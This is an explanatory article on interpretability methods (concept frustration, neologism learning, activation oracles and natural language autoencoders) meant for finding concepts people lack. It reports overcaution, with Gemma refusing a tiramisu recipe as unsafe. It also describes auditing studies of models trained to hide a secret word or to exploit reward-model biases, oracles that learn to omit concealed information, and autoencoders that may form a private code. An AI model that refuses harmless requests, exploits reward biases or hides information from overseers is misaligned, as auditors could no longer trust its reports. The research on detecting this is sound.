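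| Pair of known concepts | Similarity to each other | Similarity of each to effort | Product of the two | Frustrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and languages | −0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Maths and television | −0.3 | 0.5 and −0.6 | −0.30 | No |
| Languages and television | −0.3 | 0.5 and −0.6 | −0.30 | No |

A pair of concepts is frustrated if their similarity to each other has the opposite sign to the product. Effort increases both maths and language study, but the teacher's concepts for the two have negative similarity, so the pair's frustration is the size of the product, 0.25. The other two pairs score zero, so the average over all three is about 0.08.

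To measure this in a real model, Parisini and colleagues train three networks on the same activations. A concept bottleneck model predicts the known concepts and bases its answer only on them. A sparse autoencoder supplies dictionary entries, each of which might be the hidden concept. An ordinary classifier predicts the answer without using any named concepts. The similarity between a known concept's direction q and a dictionary entry's direction d is

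similarity(q, d) = qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq × dᵀFd).

If F is the identity matrix, this is cosine similarity. Parisini and colleagues instead calculate F by averaging p(1 − p)ggᵀ over inputs on which the ordinary classifier is unsure. Here p is the classifier's probability for one of two answers, and g lists how much its output changes with each number in the activation. Calculating F this way gives little weight to directions that don't affect the answer.

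They first simulated the Earth example. Frustration was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one, where depth has no effect on either distance. With cosine similarity, the two cases did not differ significantly.

They then created 600 artificial datasets. When the hidden concepts contradicted the relations among the known ones, the concept bottleneck model predicted both the answer and the known concepts less accurately. The ordinary classifier did about as well as when the hidden concepts fitted the known ones, so the task itself had not become harder. For this kind of data, they also proved that the best possible accuracy using only the known concepts is

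accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √(R/U),

where R is the part of the variation behind the answer that the known concepts can predict, and U is the rest, including noise. If R equals U, the best possible accuracy is 75%. If a contradiction cuts R to a third of U, it falls to 67%.

The tests on real data were smaller. In one, a model had to recognise sarcastic headlines using the concepts of positive and negative sentiment. The hidden concept was the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both. In the other, a model had to tell gulls from terns using the concepts of white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the hidden concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the hidden concept to the model reduced the frustration between the other two concepts. The evidence is thin because both reductions were barely statistically significant across ten training runs that shared most of their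 data.

Parisini and colleagues also knew each hidden concept in advance and chose it because it caused a contradiction. Their method would miss a concept that fits the expected pattern. For instance, a preference for maths over languages would increase one kind of study and reduce the other, as the teacher expects, so the teacher could lack that concept and see no frustration. The method also looks for the hidden concept among dictionary entries, so it could draw attention to an entry nobody can name, but it can't find a concept that has no entry. In a large dictionary, some entries will probably contradict a known pair by chance.

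### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers should coin a word for an entry they can't name, because the nearest familiar word would hide how the entry differs from the human concept.

Hewitt and colleagues also argue that words have a useful level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Most words fall between these extremes, and they think explanations of AI should similarly fall between a record of every calculation and a test of the model's behaviour. People can also combine words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be awkward to do with paragraph-long definitions.

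The paper replies to several objections:

- **Larger models will come to share our concepts.** Hewitt and colleagues answer that models already respond to things people can't make sense of, such as a meaningless change of one word in a prompt that completely changes the answer.
- **Existing words are enough if the description is long enough.** They grant this, but think such descriptions too slow to use.
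- **A complete map of a model's parts would explain it.** They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and this has not been enough to understand the worm.

The second objection has some force, since people usually understand something in existing words before they coin a new one for it. A physicist can explain entropy to a student in ordinary language, and the word then saves time. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They recommend coining words for concepts just beyond what people understand now, the same range in which Schut and colleagues hoped to teach grandmasters.

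### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

The later paper Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tests a way to do this. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by an embedding, a list of numbers that enters the network in place of the word. The method adds one embedding and leaves the rest of the model unchanged:

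1. Invent a word and give it the embedding of an unrelated existing word.
2. Collect questions, each with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't, and add "Give me a ___ answer" to each question, with the new word in the blank.
3. Adjust only the new embedding, so that the model becomes more likely to give answers that show the concept.
4. Ask the model for synonyms of the new word or a description of it. The paper calls the reply a self-verbalization.
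5. Replace the new word in the prompt with the reply and check whether it has the same effect. This is called plug-in evaluation.

Because the rest of the model is frozen, the new word can only trigger something the model can already do. The model also behaves exactly as before when the word isn't in the prompt.

Hewitt and colleagues tested seven concepts on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, with 2,100 training examples per concept. The table shows how far each prompt moved the concept's strength from its level in Gemma's ordinary answers (0%) toward its level in the training answers (100%).

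| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
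| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The new words worked well for every concept except long answers. Long descriptions did nearly as well on average, but single synonyms did much worse.

### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

The best-known synonym, "lack", came from an earlier, informal experiment that trained an invented word on single-sentence answers. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training answers. "Lack" also reduced the median answer from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model that had never been trained on the invented word.

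Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects a model much as another word does, even though the two seem unrelated to people. Another, "unrivaled", made Gemma's answers more flattering. An odd request might shorten answers just because it is odd, but "record", another of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word, had no effect on length. Testing many random words would show more clearly how unusual "lack" is.

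Some of the synonyms seem to describe the word whose embedding the researchers started from, rather than the concept. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms closed at most 5% of the gap, so they are almost no help in understanding what the new words do.

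The long descriptions have problems too. Gemma answered a questionnaire about each new word, and Gemini-2.5-Flash summarised the answers as a prompt. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini may have based its summary on how often Gemma used the word in its answers rather than on Gemma's description. If so, the description comes partly from an outside observer.

A description can also pass plug-in evaluation without being accurate. The researchers trained the word for wrong answers on deliberately incorrect answers, but one description of it was an instruction to reply with random characters, misspellings or unhelpful remarks. Gibberish is also incorrect, so this description would score well on a test that only measures how wrong the answers are. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that researchers don't know under what conditions models can describe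 what they have learned.

### Words for concepts that people lack

The researchers already had the seven concepts, since they had to write or generate examples of them. Two other experiments come closer to finding a concept that people lack.

In one experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught Gemma a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. People have no everyday word for this property. With the new word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers had this property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This suggests that a weaker model can learn to use a concept defined by a stronger one. But the experiment didn't test whether people learned what makes an answer probable.

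In the other experiment, from their earlier position paper, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim taught an older Gemma model a word for answers that the model itself rated highly. They then asked for answers that were "extremely" or "extremely not" good in this sense. On average, Gemma rated the first group 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. In one answer from the second group, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe, saying it might be unsafe, which fits its tendency to rate its own refusals low. People could learn something about the model's standards by reading such answers, but the difference in ratings was small and the concept of a good answer was hardly new.

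Neither experiment tested whether people could use a new word correctly. The grandmasters improved at AlphaZero's concepts but had no names for them, and the researchers' word in this experiment worked whether or not anyone understood it. A better test would give people the model's description of the word and ask them to predict which new answers fit it.

A model's description of a concept may also reflect what people expect to hear. Like the human simulator in the SmartVault example, the model might translate an unfamiliar concept into the nearest familiar idea because that is what a person would say. Plug-in evaluation would catch this only if the tests included cases where the familiar idea and the original concept affect the model's answers differently.

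### Translating activations into text

Neologism learning requires examples of the concept. Methods that translate activations directly into text don't, so they could in principle reveal a concept nobody was looking for. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that, unlike a dictionary or a fixed set of probes, free text isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts.

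One of the two main designs is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, which it receives alongside the text of the question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came next.

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, learns to describe activations without needing known answers. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs for three Claude models recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

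That result gives some support to the view that existing words are enough, since ordinary English carried most of the information. But each description took up to about 500 tokens, the sort of length that Hewitt and colleagues consider impractical. The missing 20 to 40% could also include information that is hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't verbalise some of what it represents, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

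### Tests on secrets the tools had not seen

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on information absent from their training, using models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle was trained on activations only from the model before this fine-tuning. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

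In another test, the researchers taught models facts (such as a favourite food) about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained oracle scored about 5% on the open models. The models themselves may partly explain the low scores, since they often failed questions about the same facts when the researchers changed the wording.

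Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied NLAs trained only on the original models to versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The verbalizer recovered the secret word for most models. This subtraction works for a model and its further-trained version, but not directly for two models whose activations aren't aligned.

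Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more demanding test on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models. A dictionary trained on generic text had missed the idea connecting these biases. An NLA was also trained on generic text, but its output revealed this idea and sometimes included the name of the fictional Oxford study that had described the biases. AI auditors using the NLA could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the model's training data.

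This is the best evidence so far that translation into text can find a concept missing from a dictionary. But the NLA started as a copy of the model under study, so its parameters already contained what that model had learned from the documents. The result also depends on the choice of layer, since the text from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them.

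A copy of a stronger model would share that model's concepts, but people who used the copy to explain the model's activations would have to trust the model they were checking. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes an alternative in which one language model explains the activations of others, including models of different families and sizes, with a small adapter for each. This model performed about as well as models explaining their own activations, but the tests used tasks such as finding facts and summarising texts, which don't require unfamiliar concepts.

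Most of the other secrets were ordinary too. "Moon" and "pizza" were new only in their connection to a particular model or person, so any language model could have named them. Researchers can also make such tests easier by listing possible answers in advance, which wouldn't be possible with an unknown concept. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that four oracles all identified secret words more accurately when they scored the answers on such a list.

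*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes testing whether an NLA can reveal the native language of people who wrote essays in English, which doesn't depend on planted secrets. A model might use a writer's native language to predict the next word, although its training as an assistant probably never taught it to mention that language. The researchers can check the answer, but again only because they already have the concept.

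### Descriptions that work without being true

Rebuilding an activation doesn't require a true description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the part about the words is enough to rebuild the activation, the part about the model's decision could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

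Before the main training, developers usually teach an NLA to imitate sensible guesses about what an activation represents. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested an NLA that was first taught to imitate deliberately implausible guesses instead, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After the main training, it rebuilt the activations of Qwen2.5-7B almost as well as an NLA with a normal start, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In the normal version, the share of plausible statements fell during training from 21% to 7.6%.

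These results come from one fairly small model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat in their own NLAs. Still, the small model's results suggest that the two networks can develop a private code in which ordinary words lose their usual meanings. "Dogs" could stand for baking, much as "lack" stood for brevity. An NLA could use such a code for a concept people lack, and readers would see only a familiar word that seemed out of place.

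An oracle can also learn to leave a concept out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on models that were hiding a secret word, and the oracles became worse at finding that word.

| Model whose activations the oracle was trained on | Secret words named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
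| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures come from models that gave hints and had no ordinary conversations mixed into their secret-word training. That probably helps explain why the 94% is so much higher than the 21% reported by Karvonen and colleagues, whose models' training data was 90% general chat. Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the secret word inside the oracle with a probe, so the information was in the oracle but missing from its answers. If the same happens with concepts that are always present in a stronger model, an oracle trained on that model could omit the concepts that distinguish that model from weaker ones.

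Researchers can check a description by changing it and observing what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the NLA's description with a mouse, turned both descriptions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. About half the time, the model ended the rhyme with "mouse" or a similar word. This is better evidence than a reconstruction score because the researchers used the description to predict a change in behaviour. They could use the same check on a concept that people lack only if they first understood it well enough to know what change to expect.
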